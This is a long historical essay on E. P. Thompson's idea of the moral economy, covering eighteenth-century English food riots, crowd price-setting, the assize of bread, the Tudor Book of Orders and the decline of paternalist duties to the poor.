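# The moral economy and the end of paternalist obligations to the poor under markets

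## What the moral economy was and why its end matters

In August 1795, when bread prices in England were very high, a crowd at Handborough in Oxfordshire stopped a waggon of wheat and flour, and some women climbed up and threw the sacks onto the roadside. The crowd offered the owner forty shillings a sack and told him they would take the flour by force if he refused. He agreed, and they paid for at least fifteen sacks, giving the money to the local constable.

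In *The Moral Economy of the English Crowd in the Eighteenth Century*, the historian E. P. Thompson (1971) took this episode from witnesses' statements and used it and many like it to describe what he called the moral economy. The term means shared beliefs about fair dealing in necessities, together with the customs and actions that upheld them. In Thompson's strict sense, it concerns food during a dearth, when food is scarce and very expensive but there is no outright famine. People believed that flour or bread had a customary price, which the neighbourhood accepted as fair even if sellers could get more. When sellers asked for much more, a crowd might resort to what historians call price-setting, forcing a sale at the price it thought right and usually handing the money to the owner.

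Many of the people who governed the crowd held a matching belief in paternalism, the idea that those with property and authority owe protection to the poor, who owe deference and work in return. Whoever wrote the epitaph of Humphrey How, a porter at a great house in Warwickshire who died in 1688, praised him for giving alms out of his lord's store and told the poor not to rail at rising markets, since the price at the gates of the house was still the same. Paternalists could also be harsh. *Paternalism, the Magistracy and Poor Relief in England, 1795–1834* points out that the same squire could prosecute famished poachers with the full force of the game laws and have his female relatives hand out provisions to the hungry.

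Political economy was the new science of wealth, associated above all with Adam Smith. His followers wanted the grain trade left free because they expected profit-seeking dealers to share out a short harvest better than magistrates could. Contrasting it with a "moral" economy can suggest that a food rioter might be more moral than a disciple of Smith. Thompson (1991), in *Customs in Common*, complained that nothing had annoyed his critics more than this idea, and he denied having meant it. He accepted that Smith wanted cheap and plentiful food, but argued that the older writers on trade began from what farmers, dealers and magistrates owed to other people, while in the new theory such questions survived only in the opening and closing remarks. Elizabeth Fox-Genovese, another historian, objected that supporters of each doctrine considered it moral and that both doctrines served a ruling class,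 and Thompson largely agreed.

### Bread and government

In years of high prices, a labourer's family might spend more than half of its weekly budget on bread. If the price of a loaf then rose by half, buying the same amount would take another quarter of the budget. Most of this bread was made from wheat. One estimate from the 1760s put the number of wheat-eaters in England and Wales at 3.75 million out of about six million people, with the rest living on rye, barley or oats. Thompson wrote of a "bread-nexus" in this society, a play on the "cash nexus" of the industrial age, in which money payment is the only tie between people. Nineteenth-century workers fought their employers mainly over wages, but their grandparents were quicker to anger over prices and rose up in large numbers in years including 1740, 1756–7, 1766–7, 1795 and 1800–1.

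These were dearths, not famines. Thompson knew of no published evidence for a full subsistence crisis in eighteenth-century England, and the death toll in 1795 was far lower than France's that year. Still, people suffered severely. Before the Cornish tin miners rose up, men had been fainting at work, and workmates in scarcely better condition carried them home.

Justices of the peace were the officials who had to face angry market crowds. Worcester People and Places' *The Justices of the Peace* (2023) describes them as unpaid local gentlemen who tried minor cases and were central to local administration. Parishes relieved their own poor out of a local rate, and the justices supervised the parish officers and settled the many disputes. They had very little force to call on. England had no professional police, and most towns relied on constables and night watchmen. The West India Committee's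 *Policing before 1798* (2020) describes these men as normally untrained and unpaid, working alongside another job and mostly responding to information about offences. A magistrate could send for troops, but crowds knew they might take two or three days or longer to arrive. After the soldiers left, he had to go on living among the people they had been sent against.

### Riot as a reflex of hunger

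Thompson opposed what he called the "spasmodic" view of popular history. On this view, common people before the French Revolution appear in the record only in sudden outbursts, which are fully explained by the bad harvest or slump in trade that provoked them. His main example was the economic historian W. W. Rostow, who in 1948 combined an index of unemployment with one of food prices into a "social tension chart" meant to track disturbance. Thompson accepted the obvious point that hungry people protest, but objected that this approach left out the more interesting question of what people do when they are hungry, and how custom and reason shape it.

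Thompson argued that almost every crowd action of the eighteenth century was driven by a "legitimizing notion" rather than by reflex. The participants believed they were defending traditional rights or customs, and the wider community generally supported them. People broadly agreed on what farmers, millers, bakers and dealers could properly do, and violations of these standards set off riots as often as actual want did.

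The best support for this comes from how crowds behaved. Charles Wilson, another economic historian, had cited the tin miners who broke into granaries at Falmouth in 1727 as an instance of plunder. Thompson went back to the magistrates' own report and found that most of the miners who carried off corn gave it away or sold it at a quarter of the price. The magistrates concluded that the scarcity must have been a pretence, but Thompson thought they had failed to understand what they saw. At Honiton in Devon in 1766, lace-workers took corn from farmers, sold it in the market at the popular price, and then brought the farmers the money and the empty sacks, behaviour that an instinctive reaction to hunger does not explain.

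Episodes like these show that a pattern existed, but they are weaker evidence of how common it was. Thompson himself acknowledged that many people took the chance to carry off goods without paying. He also did not try to explain where and when riots broke out, and John Stevenson, a historian of popular protest, complained that the essay contains almost nothing about why some places rioted constantly and others hardly ever did. Thompson replied, fairly, that this had not been his subject. His argument therefore covers the form that riots took and the reasons rioters had, but not how often they rioted.

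Thompson's later essay makes a stronger case against the spasmodic view than his first did, by pointing out that far worse hunger has often produced no riots. In the Bengal famine of 1943–44, a medical officer testified, people died in the streets in front of shops full of grain. If riot were a reflex response to hunger, Bengal should have had more riots than Oxfordshire. The comparison does not prove that moral belief made the difference, however. People far gone in starvation have no strength to riot, and Thompson observed that rioters tend to come from groups who sense that they still have a little power to help themselves. The difference may therefore depend on whether people expect to gain anything by rioting, whatever they believe about justice.

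### How far the term should reach

The practice is much older than the phrase. The historian Buchanan Sharp points to English food riots in 1347, according to *Mob rule with an eye for morals*, a Times Higher Education review of essays from a 1992 conference on the moral economy. Thompson suspected that the phrase dated from the late eighteenth century but could not find his references. The early use closest to his own came in 1837 from Bronterre O'Brien, a leader of the Chartists, who campaigned for working men to have the vote. "There is a moral economy as well as political", O'Brien wrote, and he accused the political economists of keeping it out of sight. They explained how large capitals and the division of labour made goods cheaper, he said, but left out the "inferior human being" that a lifetime at one fixed task must produce.

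O'Brien's complaint was about work, not bread in particular. Other writers of the period used the phrase in other ways. The poet Robert Southey set moral against political economy, and in 1835 Andrew Ure wrote of the moral economy of the factory system in a very different sense from O'Brien's. Norbert Götz (2015) argues in *'Moral economy'* that Thompson's meaning is only a small part of this longer history, and that scholars have no reason to limit the term to crowd rights that the market ended. He is probably right about the history of the term, but that does not settle which meaning is the most useful.

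Thompson first used the phrase "moral economy" in print in 1963, in *The Making of the English Working Class*, where he described the food riots of 1795 as a last desperate effort to bring back the old paternalist moral economy. By 1991 many others had taken up the phrase, and he restated his own usage as confined in general to confrontations in the marketplace over access to essential food. He considered these conflicts distinctive because, in times of dearth, a recognisable set of beliefs and customs surrounded the marketing of food, the crowd made definite claims on the authorities, and profiteering while lives were at risk provoked a special fury.

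Thompson then considered broader uses of the term, and accepted some more readily than others. Keith Snell, a historian of the rural poor, had extended it to the poor laws, yearly hirings, fair wages and even leisure. Thompson answered that if values alone made a moral economy, "we will be turning up moral economies everywhere". Adrian Randall had applied the term to the Gloucestershire weavers, who appealed to custom and old statutes in their industrial disputes of 1756 much as they did in the food riots of 1766. Thompson was "more than half persuaded" by this. William Reddy expected something like a moral economy to emerge wherever industrial capitalism spreads. Thompson liked his suggestion that such ideas need not look backward, but thought that broadening the term made it less precise.

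The most influential extension came from the political scientist James C. Scott, whose *The Moral Economy of the Peasant* (1976) studied villages in Lower Burma and Vietnam. Food there depended on access to land, so Scott looked at land use and at ties between patrons and clients, in which a richer person gives protection in exchange for a poorer person's labour, loyalty or deference. He found that both rested on a subsistence norm, the belief that everyone in a community has a claim to enough to live on before others profit. Thompson sympathised with Scott. He wrote of the term in general that he had no right to patent it and was no longer answerable for how others used it.

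E. P. Thompson took little comfort in the success of the term "moral economy". According to *I Am No Longer Answerable for Its Actions*, an essay on his later thought, he watched grimly as talk of the "market economy" flourished while his own phrase, taken out of context, risked becoming a catchphrase. Later scholars have had similar worries. Carrier (2018), in *Moral economy*, finds a confusing variety of meanings and some uses in which the term is an empty symbol, and Siméant (2015), in *Three bodies of moral economy*, warns against using it too loosely. Palomera and Vetta (2016), in *Moral Economy*, attribute part of the problem to a growing interest in values for their own sake, which has led scholars to neglect the production and distribution of resources.

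That last criticism matters most for explaining why the rich ever met their obligations. A definition made up only of values assumes that values were the reason. *EP Thompson's moral economy and legacy* (Kirk, 2025) stresses that Thompson's narrow version places the values inside particular social relations and a particular balance of forces between classes. This leaves open how much each contributed. In a letter to Thompson, the sociologist Charles Tilly suggested a practical test, which is that the term makes sense when people can claim a good on grounds other than money and third parties will act to support the claim. The Handborough case, in which the constable held the cash, passes this test.

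### Belief, need or fear

Belief is one of three things that could have sustained these duties. Landowners and magistrates may have thought that they owed the poor protection, or at least that their authority depended on being seen to give it. Thompson argued that rulers who denied the duty during a dearth risked weakening their legitimacy.

Another is mutual dependence. Where the rich depend on the poor for labour, consent or military service, and the poor depend on the rich for land, wages or relief, the rich keep the poor fed partly out of self-interest. Many grain farmers kept selling cheap corn to labourers, but Thompson notes that they sold it only to regular workers hired by the year, and only in certain districts. They seem to have been looking after their workforce more than honouring a claim that everyone had.

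Fear was also a motive. The owner of the flour at Handborough gave way to a crowd that had threatened to use force, and Thompson thought that a riot in the next parish did more to encourage charity than the sight of a humble labourer kneeling in church.

These are hard to separate in English history because more than one of them changed at the same time. Thompson placed the break during the wars with revolutionary France. Belief was weakening by then, because ministers and many magistrates were coming to accept political economy's argument that forcing prices down did harm. The gentry's fear of the poor had, if anything, grown, since they now saw sedition in ordinary price-setting. But the threat of invasion had also led to the creation of the Volunteers, and magistrates who could quickly call on these part-time soldiers had less reason to bargain. Fear therefore seems to have protected the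 poor only while repression was slow or difficult.

Most of the rich still needed labourers in 1801. In an economy where AI systems did most of the work, that need could disappear too. The question is whether belief, need or fear can sustain a duty to the poor when the other two have gone.

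## How the regulated grain market was supposed to work

For most of the eighteenth century, English law gave some backing to the duty to keep food within reach of the poor. In *The Moral Economy of the English Crowd in the Eighteenth Century*, Thompson drew on statutes, common law and custom to reconstruct what he called the paternalist model, an ideal of how corn (any cereal, but chiefly wheat) should pass from farmer to consumer. Real markets had moved far from this ideal, but governments often returned to it in emergencies until the 1770s, and many local magistrates continued to appeal to it after that.

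### The market

Farmers had to bring their corn in bulk to the local market and sell it in the open. They could not sell a crop while it stood in the field, hold it back for a better price, or sell by sample, which meant showing a buyer a small bag of grain and agreeing a price for the rest. Trading began when a bell rang, and the poor had the first chance to buy, in small quantities and with supervised weights and measures. Larger dealers, who needed a licence, could buy only after a second bell.

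Dealers also had to avoid three offences that Parliament had codified under Edward VI in the mid-sixteenth century. Forestalling meant buying goods before they reached the market, regrating meant buying them to resell in or near the same market, and engrossing meant buying up stocks to raise the price. A dealer could not resell corn at a profit in the market where he had bought it until three months had passed. Middlemen were therefore legally suspect for most of the century, although towns outside the main corn districts could not have fed themselves without them.

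Measures mattered almost as much as prices. An act passed under Charles II gave poor buyers the right to shake the measure, so that the grain settled and they got more of it. The act was also meant to make the Winchester bushel of eight gallons the national standard, but this failed completely. In the 1690s a bushel held sixteen gallons at Stamford, twenty-four at Carlisle and thirty-two at Chester. When Hampshire dealers changed from a nine-gallon bushel to the Winchester in the 1790s, a local writer noted that people were paying as much for eight gallons as they used to pay for nine. The price per gallon had risen by an eighth, although the price per bushel had not changed.

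### The mill and the oven

Many poor families baked their own bread from grain they took to a miller, who kept part of it as a customary toll. In the paternalist model, the miller served the community for a fair allowance and not for profit. But the toll was a weak safeguard, because the miller took a fixed proportion of the grain or flour, which was worth more whenever prices rose.

In London and other large towns, where most people had long since stopped baking at home, magistrates could set an assize of bread, an official schedule that tied the price or weight of a loaf to the price of grain or flour and fixed the baker's allowance. The calculation started from a 280-pound sack of flour. The General Assembly of Nova Scotia's *An Act to regulate the Assize of Bread* (1796) repeats the English rule of the 1750s that a sack should make twenty peck loaves of 17 pounds 6 ounces each. This equaled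 eighty quartern loaves, each a quarter of the weight of a peck loaf.

Magistrates set the price of a quartern loaf by adding the baker's allowance to the price of a sack of flour and dividing by eighty. The table below is based on an assumed allowance of ten shillings (s) a sack, with twelve pence (d) to the shilling.

| Flour, per sack | Baker's allowance | Total | Price of quartern loaf | Baker's part of it |
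|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40s | 10s | 50s (600d) | 7.5d | 1.5d |
| 80s | 10s | 90s (1,080d) | 13.5d | 1.5d |

The assize capped the baker's margin but not the price of grain, which made up most of the cost of a loaf. If flour doubled in price, the loaf would go up by 80 per cent and the baker would still get 1.5d. *The Assize of Bread at Oxford, 1794-1820* (Ballard, 1907) collects the official prices from the local newspaper. The lawful price of a peck loaf of household bread, the coarser and cheaper kind, rose from 2s in August 1798 to 7s in March 1801, then fell to 2s 5d by late October.

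The ten-shilling allowance is realistic, if a little generous. One worked example in the Nova Scotia act uses an allowance of 4s per hundredweight of flour, or exactly 10s a sack, and another uses 3s, or 7s 6d a sack. An English sheet of June 1796, *Assize of bread*, gives the bakers' allowance as 1s 6d. If that was per bushel of flour, as was usual, it also comes to 7s 6d a sack, since a sack held five bushels. The lower figure would reduce the price of the loaf by less than a halfpenny.

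The yield of eighty loaves is less certain. According to *Baking*, in the 1842 edition of Encyclopaedia Britannica, bakers sometimes got 82, 83 or even 86 loaves from a sack and sometimes scarcely 80, depending on the quality of the flour. The baker kept whatever he made above eighty. Five extra loaves would have earned him about 3s at the lower price in the table and more than 5s at the higher one, so his margin could grow a little when prices were high. But a failed harvest probably meant a lot of bad flour, which absorbs less water and makes fewer loaves.

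Magistrates could also lower the price of bread at the baker's expense. The mayor set the assize of bread in most towns, but at Oxford the university did. In November 1801 the *Oxford Journal* reported a complaint that the university had reckoned wheat at 7s 9d a bushel when it was selling for nearly 8s 5d, which cost the bakers 3s 4d a sack. Ballard thought the complaint had some basis, because household bread in Oxford was often 2d or 3d a peck loaf cheaper than in the neighbouring district of Wootton. The figures are consistent, since 2d on each of twenty peck loaves is 3s 4d, a third of a ten-shilling allowance. If the complaint was true, the bakers bore the whole cost of the cheaper bread and the farmers lost nothing.

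Bakers who sold underweight bread paid a fine for each missing ounce. In July 1795, Oxford University's vice-chancellor fined a local baker £5 for bread that was 20 ounces short. The Encyclopaedia Britannica described the law as too severe, because a baker could be penalized for one missing ounce when loaves of the same shape from the same oven could differ by more than four.

The earliest versions of the assize, from about 1200, varied the weight of the loaf instead of its price. A loaf cost a farthing, a quarter of a penny, and shrank as wheat became more expensive. The blogger jefftk points out in *English Bread Regulations* (2020) that the farthing was the smallest coin, and that changing the size of a loaf is easier than minting tiny coins. The Nova Scotia table still worked this way. When flour and baking together cost 24s a hundredweight, a shilling bought a loaf of 5 pounds 12 ounces,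 and at 48s it bought half as much.

*Baking for the common good* (Davis 2004) argues that the medieval lawmakers' reasoning behind the assize suited the circumstances and retail practices of the time. Davis disagrees with historians' earlier view that the lawmakers had designed the assize badly and that it never gave bakers the steady allowance it promised, but he also finds a basic flaw in the design that affected enforcement.

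It is doubtful whether the later assize made bread any cheaper. It was meant to stop bakers from profiting on the bread of the poor, which gave them an incentive to make as little household bread as possible, and to make it nasty. In April 1815, Hansard records, the MP Frankland Lewis told the House of Commons that magistrates could choose whether to set an assize. He said Birmingham had none, and a company there sold the quartern loaf for 8.25d, with wheat at 65s a quarter (eight bushels), while paying its shareholders 20 per cent. He admitted the bread was not quite as white as London's.

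Hansard reports that a Commons committee concluded that June that the assize tended to raise the price of bread. Lewis was hardly neutral, since he went on to propose its repeal in London, but the finding is plausible. If magistrates passed every rise in the price of flour on to the customer, bakers as a group had little reason to resist the millers.

The assize also had a political use. Charles Smith, who argued for free trade in corn in the 1750s, still wanted large towns to keep the assize because it satisfied people that the baker was charging no more than the magistrates thought reasonable. Thompson observed that it gave bakers some protection from angry customers, whom they faced every day.

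### The Book of Orders

The assize could not lower the price of corn itself. For that, Tudor and Stuart governments relied on emergency instructions to magistrates, codified between about 1580 and 1630 and known as the Book of Orders. They issued these mainly in bad years. *Dearth and the English Revolution* lists dearths in 1586–7, 1594–7, 1622–3 and 1629–31, and there are printed orders from each of them. The government of James VI/I reprinted its 1608 orders when corn ran short again in 1622.

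The 1595 version, *A New Charge given by the Queen's commandment*, sets out the procedure. The justices of each county divided it among themselves and summoned about thirty-six respectable inhabitants in each district to form juries, with as few big corn farmers among them as possible. The juries had to find out how many people each corn-owning household fed, how many acres it would sow, how much grain it held and what bargains it had made to buy or sell. They also had to search the justices' own barns. The justices then allowed each household enough for food, drink and seed until the next harvest, and ordered the owner to take the rest to a named market in weekly instalments.

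At the market the owner had to sell corn in lots of four bushels or less, at the usual price that day, and could not take unsold corn home. Dealers, bakers and brewers had to wait to buy until two hours after the market was fully under way. Poor craftsmen and labourers who lived too far from the market could buy up to a bushel at a time at the farm, and the farmer had to record the buyer and the price.

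The government was less sure about how to control prices. In 1586 it allowed justices to fix the price of a bushel of each kind of grain. In 1595 it asked only that a justice stay at every market from start to finish and use "earnest persuasion" to get the poor their corn at as favourable a price as he could. Charles I's ministers used much the same words in 1630. Thompson placed the justices' power half-way between enforcement and persuasion.

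The justices could back up their persuasion with threats. They could send a stubborn owner to answer to the Privy Council, the monarch's inner body of ministers, and the 1630 orders ended with a warning that the king would have prices set if owners did not cooperate. The rules were stricter for maltsters who had hoarded barley. Under the 1595 orders, the justices could send this barley to market and decide what price and profit were reasonable.

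The 1595 orders covered much more than the sale of corn. Preachers had to urge the rich to sell to the poor below the market price, as an act of mercy. Clothiers who had made money in better times were not allowed to close down during the dearth, because their workers needed the wages. The orders also banned making starch from grain and feeding bread corn to dogs. The government expected the justices to report every month on what they had done.

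It is hard to know how much corn this provided to the poor. In his later essay, Thompson claimed that the authorities might at best hold prices down or persuade farmers to release their stocks. He drew on the historians John Walter and Keith Wrightson, who argue from seventeenth-century examples that rulers could strengthen their authority in a dearth by making a visible effort. This included punishing drunkards, swearers and gamblers along with grain dealers, since many people thought that God had sent the dearth as a judgement. The 1595 orders fit this interpretation well, because much of the material added that year is about alehouses, cards and dice.

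Surveys of barns could not do much in places that grew little corn. In north-west England, where farmers mostly kept livestock, people appear to have died of famine in the 1590s and 1620s.

The system fell into disrepair during the civil wars of the 1640s. Publishers unofficially reprinted the orders in 1662 and 1758, and eighteenth-century crowds copied parts of the procedure themselves.

### How far practice had moved

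By the early eighteenth century, many large farmers had stopped bringing their corn to market. A pamphleteer complained in 1718 that they carted in a single load "to make a show of a market" and sold the rest from samples in a bag or handkerchief. He wrote that people in some boroughs could remember four hundred loads arriving in a day, but grass now grew in the market-place. The poor of Stony Stratford in Buckinghamshire had petitioned in 1710 against farmers and dealers who traded at the barn door.

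Some farmers obeyed the letter of the law but not its purpose. In 1766 a man sent his agent to buy wheat at Chippenham in Wiltshire soon after the market bell rang. There were many loads, but every seller the agent approached said the wheat was already sold. A letter from Dorchester in 1772 accused the big farmers of agreeing on a price beforehand and refusing to sell less than forty bushels at a time, far more than a poor family could afford.

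Thompson used these complaints to warn historians against dating the change too early. Many smaller farmers still brought their grain to market in the old way, and labourers in Leeds were protesting about sale by sample in 1795, more than a century and a half after a Yorkshire farmer had described it as normal. But complaints are uneven evidence, because they show where people still expected an open market and resented losing it, not how much of the corn had gone elsewhere. By the 1790s complaints about samples had become rarer in the south and the Midlands, probably because so little corn was still sold in the old markets there.

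In practice, the poor lost the chance to buy small amounts directly from farmers and millers. David Davies, who collected labourers' budgets, wrote in 1795 that farmers no longer sold corn by the bushel to a poor man, except in a few places as a favour to their own workers. Millers would not sell less than a full sack of flour at the wholesale price. Labourers therefore had to use small shops, which charged more.

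Millers had changed even more than farmers. In 1595 the government called it "a very corrupt trade" for millers to buy corn and sell meal, and told the justices to stop them on pain of prison. By the late eighteenth century, the great millers of the Thames Valley were doing this on a large scale. The assize did not apply to them, so they could pass on any rise in the price of corn immediately. Custom did not always protect the poor from millers either. In Manchester, Bradford and Leeds, ancient rights gave certain mills a monopoly on grinding, and the owners usually sold or leased these rights to private speculators.

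Some towns still kept to the old rules. At Preston in 1795, only townspeople could buy between eight and nine in the morning. Outsiders could buy from nine, and sellers could not remove unsold goods, except fish, before one o'clock. In the same year, Exeter's authorities tried to keep hucksters and other retailers out of the market from eight until noon, and rang the Guildhall bell at both hours. Prices were very high that year, and Exeter issued its proclamation in March, so it may have been reviving a lapsed rule.

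Manchester's records cover a longer period and better show how enforcement changed. The manor court appointed market officers throughout the century, and in 1748 it fined William Wyat 20s for selling before the bell and declaring that he would sell whenever he liked. It imposed seven fines for forestalling or regrating between 1731 and 1759, and did so less often afterwards. In the dearth of 1795 it increased the number of officers appointed to prevent these offences from three or four a year to seven, then to fifteen in 1796 and sixteen in 1797. Its fines for forestalling in the later 1790s all concerned potatoes, and few of its cases at any time in the century involved wheat or oats.

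The same was true elsewhere. Most prosecutions came in years of scarcity, and nearly all were of small traders. J. S. Girdler, a Middlesex magistrate, offered rewards for information and ran his own campaign against forestallers in 1796 and 1800, but the people he convicted had made only ten or fifteen shillings. The courts did convict two large dealers, Rusby for regrating oats in 1799 and Waddington for forestalling hops in 1800. By then Parliament had repealed the old statutes, so these cases rested on the common law.

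Thompson concluded that these prosecutions were meant to show the poor that the authorities were looking after them. He also suspected that magistrates liked the law to be vague, because in a bad year they could frighten local dealers into lowering their prices without deciding whether the old rules still applied. In 1766, another year of scarcity, the Surrey magistrates asked the government whether buying by sample was still an offence. The government replied that the Secretary of State had no authority to interpret the laws, so the magistrates had to settle the question themselves.

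## How crowds set prices and made the rich pay

Crowds sometimes claimed to be enforcing the market laws. In 1693, people at Banbury and Chipping Norton who took corn out of dealers' waggons said they were "resolved to put the law in execution, since the magistrates neglected it". The earliest price-setting riot that Rose could find for *Eighteenth Century Price Riots and Public Policy in England* (1961) was in Oxford that same year, when the poor clamoured until corn fell from 9s to 6s 2d a bushel. His last important examples come from Cornwall in 1847, when copper miners forced the sale of wheat, barley and butter at Callington market. Between 1693 and 1847, crowds in many parts of England acted in much the same way, often in places that had been quiet for years.

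### Gloucestershire, 1766

The best description of how crowds set prices is in the letters that W. Dalloway, the sheriff of Gloucestershire, sent to the government in September 1766. Thompson quoted them at length in *The Moral Economy of the English Crowd in the Eighteenth Century*. The rising began on a Friday, when people blew horns to call out weavers, mechanics, labourers, apprentices and boys. They went to a grist mill near the town, cut open bags of flour, gave some away, carried some off and destroyed corn. Then they went to the main markets and set the price of grain.

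Three days after his first report, Dalloway wrote that the crowd was visiting farmers, millers, bakers and small shops, and selling corn, flour, bread, cheese, butter and bacon at its own prices. The rioters usually gave the owner the money, or left it for him if he was out. They had stolen very little, and to prevent more theft they no longer let women and boys go with them. After visiting the mills and markets around Gloucester, Stroud and Cirencester, they split into parties of fifty or a hundred to tour the villages. They asked farmers to bring corn to market at a fair price, and broke into granaries. At one farmhouse they "civilly desired" the farmer to thresh his wheat and sell it at 5s a bushel. They left after he promised to and gave them food they had not asked for.

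In the first days Dalloway had only his "javelin men", a sheriff's ceremonial escort, to send against the crowds. When a large party came to see him, they put down their cudgels, listened patiently while he told them off, and cheered the King. Then they picked up their cudgels and went back to setting prices.

The rioters were less gentle with people who resisted. After someone fired at them from a house, they wrecked the furniture and windows and stripped off some roof tiles. They later said they were sorry, because the owner had been away and had not fired the shots. Not everyone joined freely. Rioters went into the workshops and forced men out "willing or unwilling".

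Dalloway was a clothier, not a corn dealer, and may have been an indulgent witness. The government was much harsher and set up special courts to make examples of people. Thompson later traced the fates of 96 prisoners at Gloucester. Juries convicted 35 of the 75 men and 7 of the 21 women. Nine men received death sentences, though six won reprieves, and seven men and two women were sentenced to seven years' transportation overseas. Both women had stolen tenpence worth of flour, which was a felony because they took it during a series of night-time break-ins at a mill.

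### Bargaining by force

Some crowds formed on the spot, around a shop or a passing waggon, while others took planning. At Kettering in 1740, organisers advertised a football match with five hundred men a side as cover for an attack on a mill. A handwritten notice at Wakefield in 1795 asked women to meet at the New Church at nine o'clock on a Friday "to state the price of corn". In west Cornwall, tin miners went round the farms with a noose in one hand and an agreement to sell corn more cheaply in the other.

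In 1795 a baker called Thomas Smith rode into Hadstock in Essex to sell bread, and a crowd of forty or more women and children stopped him. A labourer's wife held his horse and asked whether he had lowered his price. He said the millers had not ordered him to. The crowd offered 9d for a quartern loaf, but he asked for 19d. They swore to take the bread if he refused their price, and several people began pulling loaves off the horse before he agreed to 9d.

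A seller who agreed to the crowd's price got something for his stock, and his agreement made it hard to prosecute anyone afterwards. At Portsea in Hampshire that year, the crowd paid in full the bakers and butchers who accepted its prices, and ransacked the shops of those who refused. The prices were not always so low. Quarrymen at Port Isaac in Cornwall seized barley from a warehouse and paid a fairly high price for it, 11s a bushel, but warned the owner that they would take the rest for nothing if he tried to ship it out.

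Crowds also tried to make the sale look official. At Drayton in Oxfordshire in 1766, a crowd asked John Lyford whether he was a constable and, when he said yes, told him to come to the market cross and take the money for three sacks of flour. The Oldham crowd of 1800 limited each buyer to two pecks, or half a bushel. The Honiton lace-workers who brought farmers their money and empty sacks followed the same practice with unusual care.

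The destruction of food puzzled the authorities more than the forced sales did. Hungry people scattered corn along the roads or threw it in the river, and in 1795 the Lord Chief Justice lectured them that this was no way to get more bread. Thompson argued that they were punishing the owner. Some had a specific grievance, like the tin miners who attacked a merchant at Penryn for sending them rotten, sprouting barley. Occasional punishment also made the next threat more believable.

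### Women and soldiers

Women often started these actions. In 1757 the people of St Sidwell's parish in Exeter heard that farmers asking 11s a bushel for wheat meant to raise the price to 15s. The women went to the market resolved to pay no more than 6s, and argued the farmers down to 8s 6d. When bakers tried to buy everything at that price, the women threatened to take the first baker before the mayor. The farmers then said they would bring no more corn. The women said they would take it from the ricks, and the farmers sold at 6s.

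Thompson suggested that women were prominent in food riots because they did most of the face-to-face buying and were best at spotting high prices and short weight. The historian John Bohstedt disagreed. He collected 617 riots in England and Wales between 1790 and 1810 and classed 240 of them as food riots. Women dominated 35 of these, men and women acted together in 42, and 81 involved only men. He could not tell in the other 82. He concluded that women usually joined men in food riots instead of leading them. Because he saw no evidence that women were the family's main shoppers, he also concluded that they took part as fellow earners.

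On these figures, women took part in 77 of the 158 riots where the sex of the crowd is known, or 49 per cent. Counting the unknown cases, the share could be anywhere from 32 to 66 per cent. Thompson thought even the "men only" figure was unreliable, because reports used words like "mob" or "the populace" without identifying who was in the crowd. A long newspaper account of a riot at Norwich in 1740, for example, mentions no women until soldiers shoot two of them. Thompson admitted that nobody had fully proved who did the shopping, but the Exeter women clearly knew their market.

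On several occasions in 1795, militia or regular troops also supervised forced sales, sometimes with bayonets, while their officers deliberately ignored it. Men of the 122nd Regiment at Wells in Somerset seized butter from dealers, put sentries over it, mixed it in a tub and sold it by weight at 8d a pound, though the dealers had been paying over 10d. At Chichester, soldiers and townspeople together forced the mayor to set the price of bread.

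The Duke of Richmond reported that the soldiers said they were protesting because local people got help from their parishes and from charitable subscriptions while soldiers got none. They were acting as hungry consumers as much as out of sympathy with the crowd. Their protests still alarmed the government, which relied on soldiers to put down riots, and several militiamen were executed for taking part in price-setting.

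### What Sherborne paid

John Toogood, a substantial farmer at Sherborne in Dorset, left his sons an account of how a town could buy off a riot. On market day, 30 April 1757, a crowd of poor men and women rioted in the market house, which was new in Sherborne. They then took several bags of flour from a mill and shared them out in the town. The next Monday, an anonymous letter to Toogood's brother turned up in the abbey. The brother had just sold ten bushels of wheat to a miller at 14s 10d a bushel, and whoever wrote the letter threatened to pull down his barns unless he brought his wheat to market and sold it at a reasonable price.

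Toogood and other residents acted before the next market day. They listed the neediest families and raised about £100. Then the leading inhabitants went through the town in procession while the crier announced that poor families could buy wheat every week until harvest at 8s a bushel, and that anyone who made threats or rioted would go to prison. They arranged to buy the wheat at 10s and 12s a bushel and supplied sixty bushels a week.

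| Price they paid per bushel | Loss per bushel at 8s | Loss per week on 60 bushels | How long £100 would last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10s | 2s | £6 | Nearly 17 weeks |
| 12s | 4s | £12 | Just over 8 weeks |

Thompson estimated the whole subsidy at between £100 and £200, which at these rates would cover about 17 weeks, from early May to the end of August. The £100 would therefore have been enough only if they bought almost all of the wheat at the lower price.

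The riot and the letter got the listed families wheat at 46 per cent less than Toogood's brother had been paid. But farmers could still charge other customers whatever they liked, and people from nearby parishes who came to buy corn at the market went home without any. The scheme and the threat of prison both gave the poorest families in Sherborne a reason to stay out of the next riot. Toogood nevertheless told his sons to show compassion for the poor and never to be the first to raise the price of corn.

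Landowners in Devon made a similar compromise in 1756. A crowd at Ottery had seized corn and sold it at 5s a bushel, and people were saying that they would fix the price at 4s 9d on the next market day. Sir George Yonge and two other gentlemen sent their own corn to market and sold it to the poor. They had agreed to charge a little more than the crowd's price, and Yonge sold his at 5s 3d and 5s 6d. They gave the crowd most of what it wanted without admitting that it had any right to set prices.

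The poor seem to have gained less by keeping quiet than by rioting. In 1766, the gentry at Melksham in Wiltshire rewarded more than 1,600 poor people with beef for not joining the riots nearby, but it arrived in November, months after the worst of the crisis. The historian Adrian Randall suspects that the poor of neighbouring towns that rioted may have done better.

The poor could see that when the rich subsidised corn for some people without increasing the supply, the price rose for everyone else. In 1801 protesters at Exmouth in Devon refused a subscription for this reason, and asked instead for a share of whatever corn was in stock at a price they could afford.

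### Where riots happened

Food riots made up about two-thirds of all disturbances in eighteenth-century England, according to Griffin in *Rural Workers and the Role of the Rural* (2021). They made up only 39 per cent of Bohstedt's collection, perhaps partly because it starts in 1790, when other kinds of protest were becoming more important. His count is also far from complete. It relies on the *Annual Register*, two London newspapers and letters to the Home Office. Thompson pointed out that a local study of north-west England in the same years found 46 food disturbances, only twelve of which were in Bohstedt's collection.

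Bad harvests and trade slumps clearly contributed to price-setting riots. Rose found such riots in ten of thirteen years when high food prices coincided with a trade depression. Simple hunger riots could happen anywhere in England, but price-setting seemed to him especially common in only two regions, the West Country (from Cornwall up to Gloucestershire) and the west Midlands. Cornish miners and Black Country colliers were often responsible.

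Randall and another historian of protest, Andrew Charlesworth, attribute the pattern to how people worked. Miners and weavers lived close together, were used to acting as a group and seldom depended on a single master. A farm labourer was easy to recognise and needed the goodwill of the farmer, who might also sell him cheap corn or ignore some pilfering. They argue that this made riots in farming villages extremely rare.

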